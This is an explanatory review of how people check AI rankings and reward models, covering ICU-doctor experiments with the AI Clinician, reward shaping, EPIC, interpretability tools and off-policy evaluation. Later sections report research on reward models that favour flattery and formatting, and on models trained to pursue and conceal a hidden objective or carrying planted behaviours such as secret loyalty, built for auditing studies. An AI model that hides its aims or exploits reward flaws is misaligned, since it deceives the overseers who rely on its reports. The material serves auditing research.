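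In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023), 86 intensive-care doctors prescribed both drugs in simulated cases. They saw the patient's data alone, the data with the doses other doctors had given, the data with the AI Clinician's doses, or the data with the AI Clinician's doses and an explanation. Each doctor worked under all four conditions, with different patients.

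| Added to the patient's data | Average change in fluid dose (ml per hour) | Average change in vasopressor dose (micrograms per kg per minute) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 |
| AI dose | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI dose with explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

The AI's recommended doses changed what doctors prescribed, but adding an explanation made no further difference. Doctors who rated the explanations as useful did not follow the explained advice more closely than other doctors did. The experiment measured how much doctors changed their doses, so it can't show whether the advice or the explanation improved them.

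The explanation may have had a weak effect partly because it omitted the action values within the patient's group, which were the reason the recommended dose came first. It listed the five measurements on which the patient was most typical of his group, which helps to explain why the software put him there. A doctor could agree with all five measurements and still have no reason to prefer the recommended dose to the one ranked second.

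Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) used a rebuilt version of the AI Clinician with a similar gap in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*. They trained a separate model to predict which group a patient belonged to and showed doctors that model's Shapley values. They also tried a display closer to the ranking itself, a bar chart of five treatments ordered by action value and coloured by how often doctors had given each treatment to similar patients. Twenty-four clinicians made decisions about four patients, one without the AI, one with only a recommendation, and one with each of the two displays.

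The clinicians found the AI more useful with either display than with the plain recommendation, and said it increased their confidence more, but they did not agree with its recommendations more often. They saw the displays in a fixed order, from least to most information, so growing familiarity with the system may explain part of the higher ratings. Many clinicians also followed one part of a recommendation and rejected or delayed another, for example by accepting the fluid and holding back the vasopressor, which a count of accepted and rejected recommendations would not show.

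The bar chart is still useful because it shows how close the alternatives are. While designing it, the researchers noticed that the AI Clinician often gave several treatments similar values, which a single recommendation hides. The colours show how rare each treatment was, which matters because values based on few patients are noisy. The system estimated a value for any treatment that appeared in the records more than five times in a group, so if six patients received a dose and all happened to survive, that dose could rank first by luck.

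### Stopping unsafe doses

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in Imperial College London's simulation suite. Each of 38 doctors treated six simulated patients, with a mannequin, a working monitor, paper charts and an experimenter acting as the nurse. The doctors prescribed doses, saw the AI's recommendation, prescribed again and said whether they would stop the AI if it were about to give its doses automatically. The researchers wrote the six recommendations themselves and made two of them unsafe, with extreme over- or underdoses.

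The doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones, so they met the central test of meaningful review in this setting. They either stopped or sought a senior colleague's opinion on 92% of the unsafe ones. In one unsafe case, the nurse tried to change each doctor's mind, and two junior doctors were persuaded. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that doctors would probably catch fewer ordinary errors, because the unsafe doses in the study were deliberately extreme. Even at the 83% and 29% rates, if only 50 of 1,000 recommendations were unsafe, doctors would stop about 42 unsafe ones and 275 safe ones.

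Every recommendation came with four explanations on the same screen. One described in words how far the action value of the recommended dose exceeded those of the alternatives. The others gave the predicted effect on mortality, the five most important inputs and three influential training examples. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) analysed where 19 of the doctors looked. Their gaze rested on the AI's screen an average of 962 times when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. For each explanation, the averages were 94 and 75, a difference that could easily be chance with so few doctors. The number of times doctors looked at an explanation was unrelated to how useful they found it.

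Doctors may not have needed the explanations, because an extreme dose looks wrong by itself. That would fit the finding that they did not look more at the patient's chart or monitor after seeing unsafe advice. The experiment cannot show whether the explanations helped, because every doctor had them.

Two other medical experiments tested whether explanations help people resist bad advice. Nagendran and colleagues cite a study of antidepressant choice by Jacobs and colleagues, in which explanations did not protect clinicians from deliberately poor recommendations. Festor and colleagues cite an experiment with medical images in which explanations did not help doctors identify biased models. Neither experiment involved action values, but they are more direct evidence of whether explanations help people catch errors than any study of how much doctors liked an explanation.

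### More information about the ranking

A later system from Sivaraman's group lets doctors see more of a ranking that is often wrong. It finds the 100 most similar past cases and recommends whichever of 12 treatments had the lowest death rate among them, without using reinforcement learning. Each treatment has only about eight cases on average, so much of the difference that puts one first may be due to chance. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, estimated from the records of 6,928 patients that the system's recommendations were better than doctors' decisions overall, but not where the plausible treatments differed widely.

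The researchers then gave 228 US critical-care doctors up to six complex cases and showed them the top-ranked treatment, the best two or three, or the worst one to three. Five specialists had rated every possible treatment beforehand without seeing the AI's output.

| What the doctors saw | Chose a treatment the panel rated best | Would have done so by always following the AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
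| No AI | 47.1% | – |
| Top-ranked treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Best two or three | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Worst one to three | 42.9% | 43.2% |

None of the three displays made a statistically significant difference compared with no AI. Doctors who saw only the top treatment did significantly better than those who saw the worst ones. The researchers had expected the reverse, because a list leaves more room for independent thought. Doctors chose the top-ranked treatment more often than they would have without the AI, and about equally often whether it was good or poor. When the advice was poor, they often moved to a neighbouring treatment, such as the same amount of fluid with a different vasopressor plan, and this protected them. One doctor who saw several options complained of "opposing recommendations with similar confidence".

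The lists gave no reasons for their order, and showing several options together made them look roughly equal, so the result doesn't justify hiding alternatives in general. An operator in the drone example who saw three buildings without bars would be in much the same position. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues, 2026) suggests a more promising kind of information. In its study of sepsis decisions, seeing what other doctors had done led many participants to reconsider their first choice, especially when those doctors had agreed with each other. This information can contradict the AI because it comes from outside the ranking.

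### Plausible explanations

Doctors often judge an explanation by whether it makes medical sense. Some participants in the 86-doctor experiment objected that the measurements the AI listed did not seem physiologically plausible. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, an interview study of software that predicts clinical events, seven participants wanted explanations that matched how they already understood a case. One senior doctor preferred a method because "it fits with my ground truth".

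This check is sensible when the doctor knows the subject better than the software, since a dose based on an irrelevant measurement should arouse suspicion. But it tests the stated reason, which may not be what produced the score. A language model could write a fluent paragraph about low blood pressure to justify any dose, including one that ranked first because six patients happened to do well. Nagendran and colleagues also point out that an AI may find real patterns that doctors do not recognise, and a faithful explanation of such a pattern would seem implausible. They cite an experiment outside medicine in which explanations made people follow advice more, whether the explanations were good or poor.

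To test whether an explanation is faithful, a developer has to compare it with the software. If the drone's bars show that flight risk reduced A's lead over B by 0.6, setting the two options' flight risks equal should raise that lead from 0.3 to 0.9. If the lead stays at 0.3, the explanation is wrong, even if it sounds reasonable.

### Faithful explanations of wrong scores

An explanation can pass that test and still mislead, because it explains Q, and Q is an estimate. Suppose the software counts six survivors to find in building A, but there are really four. The bars still accurately show what the software calculated, which is +1.0 for survivors, −0.6 for flight risk and −0.1 for the battery. With the right number, the survivors bar would be −1.0 and B would lead by 1.7. The explanation therefore gives the operator a plausible reason to choose the wrong building.

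Selection makes this more likely for the option at the top. In the earlier example of ten equally good buildings, the winner's score was 0.77 too high on average. Suppose the errors in the parts of the score are independent and normally distributed, and survivor forecasts account for 80% of the error variance. The survivors value then accounts for 0.62 of that 0.77 on average. The part that appears to justify the choice is therefore likely to be the one most inflated by error.

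Faithful bars are still more useful than a single total because a reviewer can check some of them separately. The operator can compare the survivor forecast with a thermal image and the battery estimate with a gauge. If she knows from a weather report that the wind at A is dangerous, a small risk bar will look wrong to her, while a total of 4.5 would not. The moon-lander researchers found the faulty values similarly, because they knew that a penalty cannot be positive. In each case, finding the error requires knowledge from outside the explanation.

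Such checks are harder when the reward itself is wrong. If the drone's reward counts one person detected three times as three survivors, the survivors bar repeats the error while accurately showing how the score was calculated. An explanation can also omit something the reward never included. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) addresses this with a robot arm that moves a mug across a table. Its software names features that the learned reward has left uncertain, such as keeping the mug away from a laptop, so that a person can demonstrate what the arm should do. Here the explanation identifies a gap in the reward instead of justifying the top-ranked action.

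## Examining the reward model itself

Developers can look for mistakes in the reward before anybody reviews a proposal. The reward may be easier to understand than the behaviour it leads to. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020) gives the example of a passenger in an unfamiliar city who cannot predict any of the driver's turns but knows that the trip will end at the airport. Interpreting a learned reward is harder than this example suggests, partly because very different reward values can lead to the same choices.

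### Different rewards, same choices

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that a designer can change a reward in the following way without changing which actions are best:

R′(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

R is the original reward for taking action a in situation s and arriving in situation s′, and γ is the discount factor. Φ (phi) gives each situation a number, which the designer can choose freely as long as it is 0 once the task is over. Researchers call this change potential shaping.

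Suppose the search drone can fly to a north street, where a search earns a reward of 4, or to a south street, where a search earns 3. The flights earn no reward, and γ is 1. The designer sets Φ to −5 in the north street, 5 in the south street, and 0 at the base and after the search.

| Step | Original reward | Reward after shaping |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fly to the north street | 0 | −5 |
| Search the north street | 4 | 9 |
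| Total for going north | 4 | 4 |
| Fly to the south street | 0 | 5 |
| Search the south street | 3 | −2 |
| Total for going south | 3 | 3 |

Anyone who saw only the shaped rewards for the two flights would expect the drone to go south, but it still goes north. Whatever Φ adds on arrival in a street, it takes away again on departure. Only the Φ of the starting point is left over, and it lowers every action value in that situation by the same amount:

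Q′(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Φ(s)

The order of the actions therefore stays the same. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number also preserves the order. Ng and colleagues proved that any other kind of addition can make a worse action rank highest in some environment. For example, if the drone gained a point for each metre it flew towards a building and lost nothing for flying away, it could collect points by flying back and forth.

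A reward model for chatbots scores a whole answer at once, so reward cannot move between steps. But people compare answers to the same question, and these comparisons don't determine the zero point of the scores, so the zero point can differ from one question to the next. A reviewer should therefore not conclude that an answer with a score of 4.5 is better than an answer to a different question with a score of 3.

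### Comparing two reward functions

Developers often check a learned reward by training a system on it and watching what the system does. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) shows how this test can miss a fault. For example, a user might rank three destinations A, B, C, while the system has learned to rank them A, C, B. The system goes to A, so the test reveals no fault. If A later becomes unreachable, the system goes to C, the user's last choice. Poor behaviour can also be misleading, because the training may have failed even though the reward is right.

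Their alternative, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), compares two reward functions directly. It begins by removing any shaping from each of them:

C(R)(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + E[γR(s′,A,S′) − R(s,A,S′) − γR(S,A,S′)]

E stands for the average over randomly drawn situations S and S′ and actions A. The formula subtracts the average reward for leaving s and adds the discounted average reward for leaving s′. If shaping has raised Φ(s), it has lowered the reward for this step and the average reward for leaving s by the same amount, so subtracting one from the other cancels it. The last term removes any constant. EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two corrected functions and turns it into a distance:

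distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

The EPIC distance is 0 for reward functions that differ only in shaping and scale, and 1 for exact opposites. Suppose the user's rewards for reaching A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0, and the learned ones are 2, 0 and 1. If the comparison gives the three destinations equal weight, the correlation and the distance are both 0.5. EPIC thus detects that the learned rewards swap B and C while A is still available and both functions rank it first.

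Gleave and colleagues also proved a limit on how much a system can lose by following the learned reward instead of the true one:

loss ≤ 16K‖R‖ × distance / (1 − γ)

‖R‖ is the typical size of the true reward at one step. K is at least 1 and grows when the comparison gives too little weight to the kinds of steps that the trained systems take. Even with K = 1 and γ = 0.9, a distance of 0.05 would allow a loss of 8‖R‖, so the guarantee is of little use unless the distance is tiny.

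A bigger difficulty is that EPIC needs a correct reward for comparison, and developers who had one would not need to learn it. Gleave and colleagues suggest training several reward models by different methods and looking for clusters, because a result reached by many methods is more likely to be right. But as with ensembles, shared biases in the training comparisons would also make the models agree. A reviewer without mathematical training could still ask the developers whether reward models trained on separate data agree about the cases she handles.

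### Simplifying a reward for a reader

Shaping can also make a reward easier to read. In *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, Jenner and Gleave (2022) used software to search for the Φ that makes a given reward as simple as possible before anyone looks at it. One version looks for a reward that is close to zero at most steps, and another for one that changes little from step to step. For the drone, the first version could turn the shaped rewards −5, 9, 5 and −2 back into 0, 4, 0 and 3.

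They tried the method in a grid world of 100 squares where only reaching one corner earned a reward. When they disguised this reward with shaping, even random shaping, the software recovered something close to the original, and a reader could again see at a glance where the goal was. The method worked much less well on rewards learned from preference comparisons. The goal became somewhat more visible, but the picture remained noisy and hard to understand.

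In a second task, driving a car up a hill, the learned rewards became clearly simpler but kept some noise. Jenner and Gleave think this noise probably shows real errors in the learned reward, because the same method produced clean results when the underlying reward was correct. If so, a reviewer could treat any noise left after simplification as a reason to ask questions. However, Jenner and Gleave relied on their own judgment of the pictures and did not test whether other people understood them better.

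### What a reward responds to

Michaud and colleagues applied saliency maps, which highlight the inputs that affect a score, to learned rewards. In one grid world, an agent had to reach a goal block in either the top left or the bottom right corner. The researchers trained a network to predict the reward (1 for covering the block, 0 otherwise) from pictures of the grid before and after each move. The saliency maps suggested that the network relied almost entirely on the picture after the move. This surprised the researchers, because computing the real reward involves locating the goal in the earlier picture. They guessed that the network had learned a cruder rule, which gives 0 if a goal block is visible after the move and 1 otherwise.

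To test the guess, the researchers made pictures that would never occur in the game. When they removed the goal block, the network gave a reward close to 1, although the agent had reached nothing. When they showed two goal blocks and the agent had just reached one of them, the reward was close to 0. With many goal blocks, it was negative. These results confirmed the guess. The network had learned the wrong rule, even though its output closely matched the true reward in the ordinary game.

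The wrong rule could still produce good behaviour. In a new grid with two goals, the network's rewards were far from the true ones, but an agent trained on them did almost as well as one trained on the true reward. Michaud and colleagues point out that the agent would behave wrongly in a grid containing an object that deletes goal blocks, because touching that object would earn the learned reward.

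The researchers found a similar result in the Atari game Seaquest. The reward model relied mainly on the on-screen score display, and its output became much noisier when they removed the display. They then trained agents with and without the display.

| Seaquest | Points after training on the true reward | Points after training on the learned reward | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score displayed | 1,746 | 712 | 41% |
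| Score removed | 934 | 540 | 58% |

The ratio may have improved by chance, since the table appears to describe one agent per setting. Still, removing the feature the reward model relied on most did not ruin the reward as a guide to action. Saliency maps do not distinguish output changes that affect the ranking of options from those that do not. Multiplying every reward by ten changes no choice, while swapping the rewards of the two best options reverses their order, even though the numbers may change very little.

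Hand-made inputs are the more useful of these tools for non-specialists. An operator who cannot interpret a saliency map can still check what score the drone's reward model gives an empty field, or the same survivor filmed three times.

In language reward models, too, a part of the network can contribute to a score without controlling it. Each layer adds to a final list of numbers, and the reward is a weighted sum of that list, so a program can split the reward exactly into one contribution per component. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) compared these contributions with how much the reward changed when a component's activity was swapped between the preferred and the rejected answer, using about 695 pairs of answers for each of two reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM. The rank correlation averaged −0.26 for Skywork and −0.03 for ArmoRM, whereas a value close to 1 would have meant that components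 with larger contributions also had larger effects.

Nadaf suggests that when one component changes, others compensate. The swaps are also an imperfect test, because they may push a network into states it never reaches in normal use. But a reviewer who received a chart of these contributions would learn almost nothing from its exact figures about what would change the score.

### Reasons in plain language

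Other researchers have a language model write the reasons in words and then test them. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) takes two answers scored by a reward model and writes short descriptions of what the higher-scored one does better. A language model then adds the described behaviour to the lower-scored answer and removes it from the higher-scored one, changing as little else as possible. If the reason is right, the lower-scored answer's reward should rise and the higher-scored answer's should fall. He, Wu and colleagues used the results of these tests to train the explainer to write better reasons, and tested it on three reward models.

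| Source of the reasons | Share that passed both tests |
| --- | --- |
| An older method with a fixed list of attributes | 19–23% |
| GPT-4o, without special training | 35–38% |
| The explainer before learning from the tests | 25–40% |
| The explainer after learning from the tests | 38–48% |

Even with the best explainer, more than half of the reasons failed at least one test, and a reader could not have told from the wording which ones. The tests are also fairly easy to pass, because they require only that the reward moves in the expected direction. A reason can pass even if the lower-scored answer stays below the other one. Rewriting may also change the length or tone of an answer by accident. He and colleagues cite a 2024 method by Reber and colleagues that reduces this problem by rewriting each answer twice, so that both versions in a comparison have the side effects of rewriting.

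A reviewer needs no technical knowledge to go through a list of tested reasons and object to those that should not matter. He et al. used software to do a version of this review. They collected reasons that seemed unrelated to quality, added the corresponding behaviours to answers people had rejected, and retrained the reward model to keep preferring the better answers. They report that this made the models more resistant to reward hacking and left their general ability largely intact.

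### Searching for the highest and lowest scores

Saliency maps and written reasons start from cases that somebody has chosen. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) instead used ten public reward models to score every possible one-token answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", then sorted the tokens by score. A token is a word or a piece of one, and each model has about 128,000 to 256,000 of them.

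Two models from the same developer ranked answers very differently. One put "love" and "wonder" near the top and mostly slurs and words for violence at the bottom. The other put "freedom" first and mostly fragments of computer code at the bottom. Both also placed neutral words for minority groups among the lowest-scored answers.

The researchers compared the models with people using data from a website where more than 12,000 visitors had chosen between pairs drawn from over 7,000 things, people and ideas. On average, a model and the human ranking agreed on the order of about 65% of pairs, and two models agreed on about 78%, where chance would give 50%. (These percentages are converted from Kendall's τ, a measure of agreement between rankings, which averaged 0.29 and 0.55.) The item "Black people" ranked 203rd in the human ranking and 6,591st on average among the models. Christian and colleagues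 suspect that the names of groups like this one appeared mostly in training examples that people had rejected as unsafe, but the developers have not documented the data well enough to check.

They also searched for longer answers with a program that repeatedly swaps tokens to raise the score. For one model, the best single token scored 4.6, but the program found that "LIFE" with two asterisks before it and a full stop after it scored 9.4. Chatbots use asterisks for bold text, so the model may have been rewarding formatting.

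One-word answers are unusual, and the researchers did not test whether a model that gives a low score to the name of a group also gives low scores to full answers that mention it. They also did not change the models to see whether the ranking of ordinary answers would improve. The website's visitors were not a representative sample of the public, so a difference between their ranking and a model's is not always an error in the model.

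Even so, this method may be the easiest for an outsider to understand, because it produces a list that anybody can read. The drone's developers could have the reward model score thousands of simulated flights and print the 20 highest and the 20 lowest. A flight that circled one building and repeatedly counted the same people would be easy to recognise there.

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) used the same search to trace where such differences come from. Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model. The study found systematic differences in values between reward models built on Meta's Llama and those built on Google's Gemma, and corresponding differences in the original language models. The differences appeared again when the researchers trained their own reward models on Llama and Gemma, using the same source and amount of preference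 data for both. An auditor who examines only the preference data would therefore miss part of what determines the reward.

### Naming the features inside

A sparse autoencoder is a network that translates the internal activity of another network into features that a person may be able to name. It approximates the activity x as a sum:

x ≈ z₁f₁ + z₂f₂ + z₃f₃ + …

Each f is a fixed pattern of activity, and each z measures how strongly that pattern is present. There are many more patterns than the original network has dimensions, but training forces nearly all the z values to be zero for any one input. The hope is that each feature then stands for a single concept. *Position* (2025), a paper on using these tools to discover unknown concepts, defines an interpretable feature this way.

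Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built a reward model whose score is a weighted sum of such features:

reward = z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ + z₃w₃ + …

A version based on an 8-billion-parameter language model has 65,536 features, at most 192 of which are active for any one answer. GPT-4o reads the passages that activate a feature and writes a label for it, such as "calculations and programming" or "ethical considerations". Zhang and colleagues changed the weights of some safety-related features and report that scores shifted as expected on the targeted answers and hardly at all on others. The formula partly guarantees this, since a weight has no effect when its feature is inactive. Whether changing a weight alters a ranking depends on the two answers being compared. If the feature is equally strong in both, the gap between their scores stays the same.

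In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested their features through the training data. They found the features whose activity differed most between the answers people had chosen and those they had rejected, and had GPT-4o rate how relevant each was to safety. On a sample of 500 features, its ratings exactly matched those of human annotators more than 80% of the time. The researchers then used 32 safety features to select the comparisons most informative about safety. When they reversed a small number of these comparisons and trained a new reward model, its safety judgements became much worse while its judgements of ordinary conversation barely changed, which indicates that the features had identified data that mattered specifically for safety. The experiment did not test whether changing a feature inside a finished model would change its rankings.

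The labels can also overstate what the features represent. In *SparseRM* (2025), only four of the ten most important features for a test of truthfulness concerned judging whether a statement is correct, and one concerned joking and pranks. A feature described in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) responds to words such as "formula" and "remember" but also to common function words. The researchers call their interpretation of it suggestive and say they do not claim that their features cause the model's reasoning.

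A reviewer could ask why a feature for joking lowers an answer's score, but she would have to trust a label that a language model wrote from examples. An answer can also have up to 192 active features, too many for her to read while deciding on a live proposal. The method is better suited to an audit, in which specialists have days to test the features that matter most.

More direct edits work for some faults. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, examined five of the best reward models and found that they still rewarded length, flattery and overconfidence, despite earlier attempts to correct this. The order of the answers and the style of particular language models also affected the scores. A simple change to the models' internal activity reduced the biases it targeted without making the scores worse overall, but other failures were harder to correct this way.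 *BiasReducer* (2026) ties parts of the internal activity to attributes named in advance, such as length and confidence, then edits the final layer so that the score depends less on those attributes. Unlike a saliency map, these methods change the score as well as describing it, but someone has to suspect a bias before it can be targeted.

### Scores for named attributes

Developers can also build a reward model around attributes people already have names for. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) introduced ArmoRM, which predicts 19 separate ratings for each answer and uses their weighted sum as the reward. A small second network sets the weights based on the question, so harmlessness can count more for a question about drugs than for one about algebra.

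This resembles the drone's table of survivors, flight risk and battery use, except that the weights change from case to case. If the developers display the ratings and weights, a reviewer can see that an answer ranked first because of, say, its rating for detail, and can object that detail counts for too much. She could also recalculate the order with a different weight to see the effect.

The ratings are as opaque as an ordinary reward. ArmoRM calculates them from the internal activity of a conventional reward model, using one added final layer and leaving the rest of the model unchanged. Zhang and colleagues also object that attribute-based models in general are opaque. They add that people must rate answers on every attribute, which costs more than simple comparisons and gives annotators more to disagree about. In Christian and colleagues' study of ten models, ArmoRM ranked the book *Gödel,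 Escher, Bach* as the greatest thing, person or concept ever. It was also the model in which Nadaf found practically no relation between a component's contribution and its effect.

Rubrics replace the trained ratings with written criteria. They are even easier to read, and a reviewer can rewrite a criterion she disagrees with. But a network that nobody can read still scores answers against the criteria. The experiment in which self-praise raised a judge's scores shows how a hidden bias can enter even when every written criterion looks sensible.

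### Looking for a hidden objective

All these methods would be more convincing if investigators could use them to find a fault they did not already know about. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, tested this on a chatbot instead of a reward model. They trained it to give answers that reward models supposedly overrate, such as recipes with chocolate added needlessly, and to conceal this aim. Four teams who knew nothing about the training then investigated the chatbot. The three teams with access to its weights and training data discovered the objective, using sparse autoencoders, searches of the data and questioning. The fourth team could only send it questions and did not find the objective.

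The result suggests that access matters a great deal, but it comes from only four teams, and the successful ones had both the weights and the data, so it doesn't show how much each helped. *AuditBench* (2026) is a larger test, with 56 language models that each have one of 14 planted behaviours, such as excessive deference to the user or secret loyalty to a country. An AI agent investigates each model with a given set of tools and then guesses the behaviour. The agents succeeded most often with tools that helped them question a model from outside, so looking inside a model does not always give an advantage.

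In both projects, researchers had planted something to find. An auditor of a working system does not know whether it has a hidden objective, and may miss one that exists. A reviewer who receives a clean audit report should therefore ask what share of planted faults the same auditors found with the same tools and access. A success rate of three in four would make the clean report meaningful evidence, but without such a figure the reviewer cannot judge how much to rely on it.

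### Models that are readable by design

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin would avoid most of these investigations by using models that people can read. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she argues that an explanation simpler than the model must be wrong in some cases. If it always matched the model, people could use it instead of the model. She also disputes the common belief that readable models are less accurate. When the data consist of meaningful measurements, such as a person's age and number of previous convictions, a short list of rules often predicts as well as a complicated model.

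More than half of the best explainer's reasons failed, which supports her first point. Her second is harder to apply to learned rewards, since the text of an answer or the pixels of a thermal image are not a few meaningful measurements. Even here, readability sometimes reduces measured performance only modestly. When the computer-use agent that repairs its own damage followed eight written criteria instead of a learned reward model, people preferred the learned version only about 56% of the time. ArmoRM scored 89.0 out of 100 on RewardBench, a test of whether reward models agree with human choices, though it scored much lower on difficult conversations (76.8) than on ordinary ones (96.9). Zhang and colleagues report that their feature-based model outperformed conventional ones.

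These comparisons all come from language models, and a loss of accuracy that hardly matters in a chatbot could matter a great deal elsewhere. If a more accurate but opaque model found survivors whom the readable one missed, insisting on readability would lead to deaths. But accuracy on a test set doesn't protect against errors on options unlike any in the test, and a reviewer is more likely to notice such an option if she can read the reward.

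How much an operator gains from a reward model with named parts depends on what those parts refer to. A drone's forecast of six survivors may come from a network that nobody can interpret, but the operator can check it against a thermal image or a later count. If a reward model rates an answer 0.8 for helpfulness, she has no such count and can only ask whether other people would have given the same rating. For rankings with serious consequences, designers would do better to build the reward from checkable quantities, even if this leaves out a vaguer attribute that predicts people's choices slightly better.

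## Testing the ranking without opening the model

An auditor who cannot see inside the drone's scoring model can still give it inputs, read its rankings and find out what happened afterwards. These tests require no knowledge of neural networks, and an outside body can run most of them without receiving the model.

### Changing one fact at a time

In the simplest test, an auditor changes one fact in a recorded situation and has the model rank the options again. Some changes, such as listing building B before building A or giving the buildings new reference numbers, should not affect the ranking. Some language reward models would fail this test because the order in which they receive two answers affects the scores they give.

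Other changes should move a score in a known direction. Suppose the auditor raises the flight risk at building A from 1.0 to 1.4. If A's score stays at 4.5, the model's weight on risk, w, is zero. If the score falls, the auditor can calculate w from the size of the drop. A score of 4.1 means w = 1, and a score of 3.7 means w = 2. The operator can then decide whether she agrees with that weight. In a neural network the weight may vary between situations, so the auditor has to repeat the test in many of them.

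The auditor should record changes in the order as well as in the scores, since a change that lowers every score equally does not affect the choice. Writing down the expected result beforehand also helps, because people can explain almost any result afterwards.

Changing a single fact can create an impossible situation, such as a smoke reading of zero alongside a camera image full of smoke. The model's response to such a case is weak evidence of how it behaves in normal use. The auditor also tests only the facts she thinks of, though examining the model's internals can help her find others.

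### Retraining the model

Training a neural network is partly random, for instance in the network's starting values and the order of the training examples. Developers can train the model several times with different random starts, or on different samples of the same data, and count how often the top option changes. An auditor needs the developers' help with the retraining but does not have to look inside any of the versions.

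Suppose the drone's scores vary independently between versions, with averages of 4.5, 4.2, 2.5 and 1.7 and a standard deviation of 0.5. A's lead over B then averages 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.71, so B outscores A in about a third of the versions, while C outscores A in only about 0.2%. An operator who learns that A came first in 66 of 100 versions can see that the order of A and B is unreliable, which she could not tell from the scores alone.

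The auditor should also ask how much the system loses when a version picks the wrong option. As with ensembles, a ranking that stays the same across versions can still be wrong, because all the versions may share a mistake.

### Checking the scores of top-ranked options

The optimizer's curse inflates the scores at the top of a ranking, so a check of forecasts against results should cover the top-ranked options separately. Suppose the drone flew 200 missions, each to its top-ranked building, with an average score of 4.5 and an average realised reward of 3.9. The scores were 0.6 too high on average, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.3 to 0.9 if the difference between score and reward has a standard deviation of 2.0. Subtracting 0.6 from every score would make the display more accurate without changing the order. But if the excess is 1.5 for smoky buildings and 0.2 for clear ones, the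 order needs correcting too.

The auditor must measure the realised reward using a source other than the system, because the drone's own detections would repeat any double counting in its forecasts. To make the result comparable to the action value, the auditor must also sum rewards over the rest of the mission using the system's discount factor.

An auditor can test a reward model trained on comparisons by showing people its top two options and counting how often they prefer the first, since its scores don't predict an amount that can be measured later. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a score gap of 0.3 predicts that people will prefer the top option 57% of the time. If they choose it in only half of several hundred such pairs, its lead was probably noise.

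### Estimating a new policy from old decisions

A system that has never acted has no results to check. Off-policy evaluation estimates how well its policy would do from records of decisions that other people or systems made. For single decisions, a standard estimate is

estimated value = (1/n) Σ [π(a|s) / μ(a|s)] r

The sum runs over n records, each with a situation s, an action a and a reward r. μ(a|s) is the probability that the past decision-makers would take that action in that situation, and π(a|s) is the probability that the new policy would. The ratio gives more weight to records of actions that the new policy is likely to take.

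Suppose that in ten past missions, operators had to choose between a near and a far building, and went to the near one with a probability of 0.8. They searched the near building eight times and the far one twice, earning rewards of 5 and 3 at the far one. A new system always ranks the far building first. Each near mission gets a weight of 0 / 0.8 = 0, and each far mission a weight of 1 / 0.2 = 5:

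estimated value = (5 × 5 + 5 × 3) / 10 = 4

Eight of the ten records drop out, and the estimate depends on two missions. If the operators went to the far building with a probability of only 0.01, each far mission would have a weight of 100. There would then be a 37% chance that 100 records contain no far mission, which gives an estimate of 0. With one far mission, the estimate equals that mission's reward. With two, it is the sum of both rewards, or about twice the right value. These errors cancel out over many sets of records, but the auditor has only one set. If nobody ever went to the far building, the records contain no evidence about it.

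The problem grows quickly when a policy makes several decisions in a row, because the ratios multiply. If doctors gave the recommended dose half the time at each of ten steps, only about one patient in 1,024 received the whole recommended course, and that patient's record has a weight of 1,024. The estimate can also be wrong because the records are incomplete. If doctors gave a drug mainly to patients who looked sicker than their charts showed, the drug will seem worse than it is.

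### Showing experts the cases that matter

Gottesman, Futoma and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning by Highlighting Influential Transitions*, developed a way for experts to inspect the few past cases on which such an estimate depends. They mainly used an estimator that averages the results of similar past cases, but their method also works with the weighting approach. The software calculates how much the estimate would change without a given step in a patient's treatment:

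influence = |estimate without the step − full estimate| / |full estimate|

The software flags every step whose influence on the estimate is above 5%. If it flags none, the estimate at least does not depend on a single record. If it flags some, a doctor judges whether each shows a typical response to treatment. No doctor is needed if a flagged step leads to a situation in which no similar patient received the treatment that the new policy would give next, because the records then cannot support an estimate. In a simulation of cancer treatment where the researchers knew the right answer, the software flagged nothing in a case with an error below 1% and found a step leading to such a situation in a case with an error of 38%.

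The researchers then evaluated a policy for treating dangerously low blood pressure on the intensive-care records of 346 patients, which contained 6,863 steps. The software flagged six steps. One, with an influence of 29%, showed a sharp, untreated fall in blood pressure. Because the patient was alert, with normal urine output and otherwise stable blood pressure, an intensive-care specialist concluded that the reading was either an error or a harmless dip. When the researchers replaced it with the last normal reading, the software no longer flagged the step. In another case, a treatment seemed to come too late, which the specialist attributed to a wrong time stamp.

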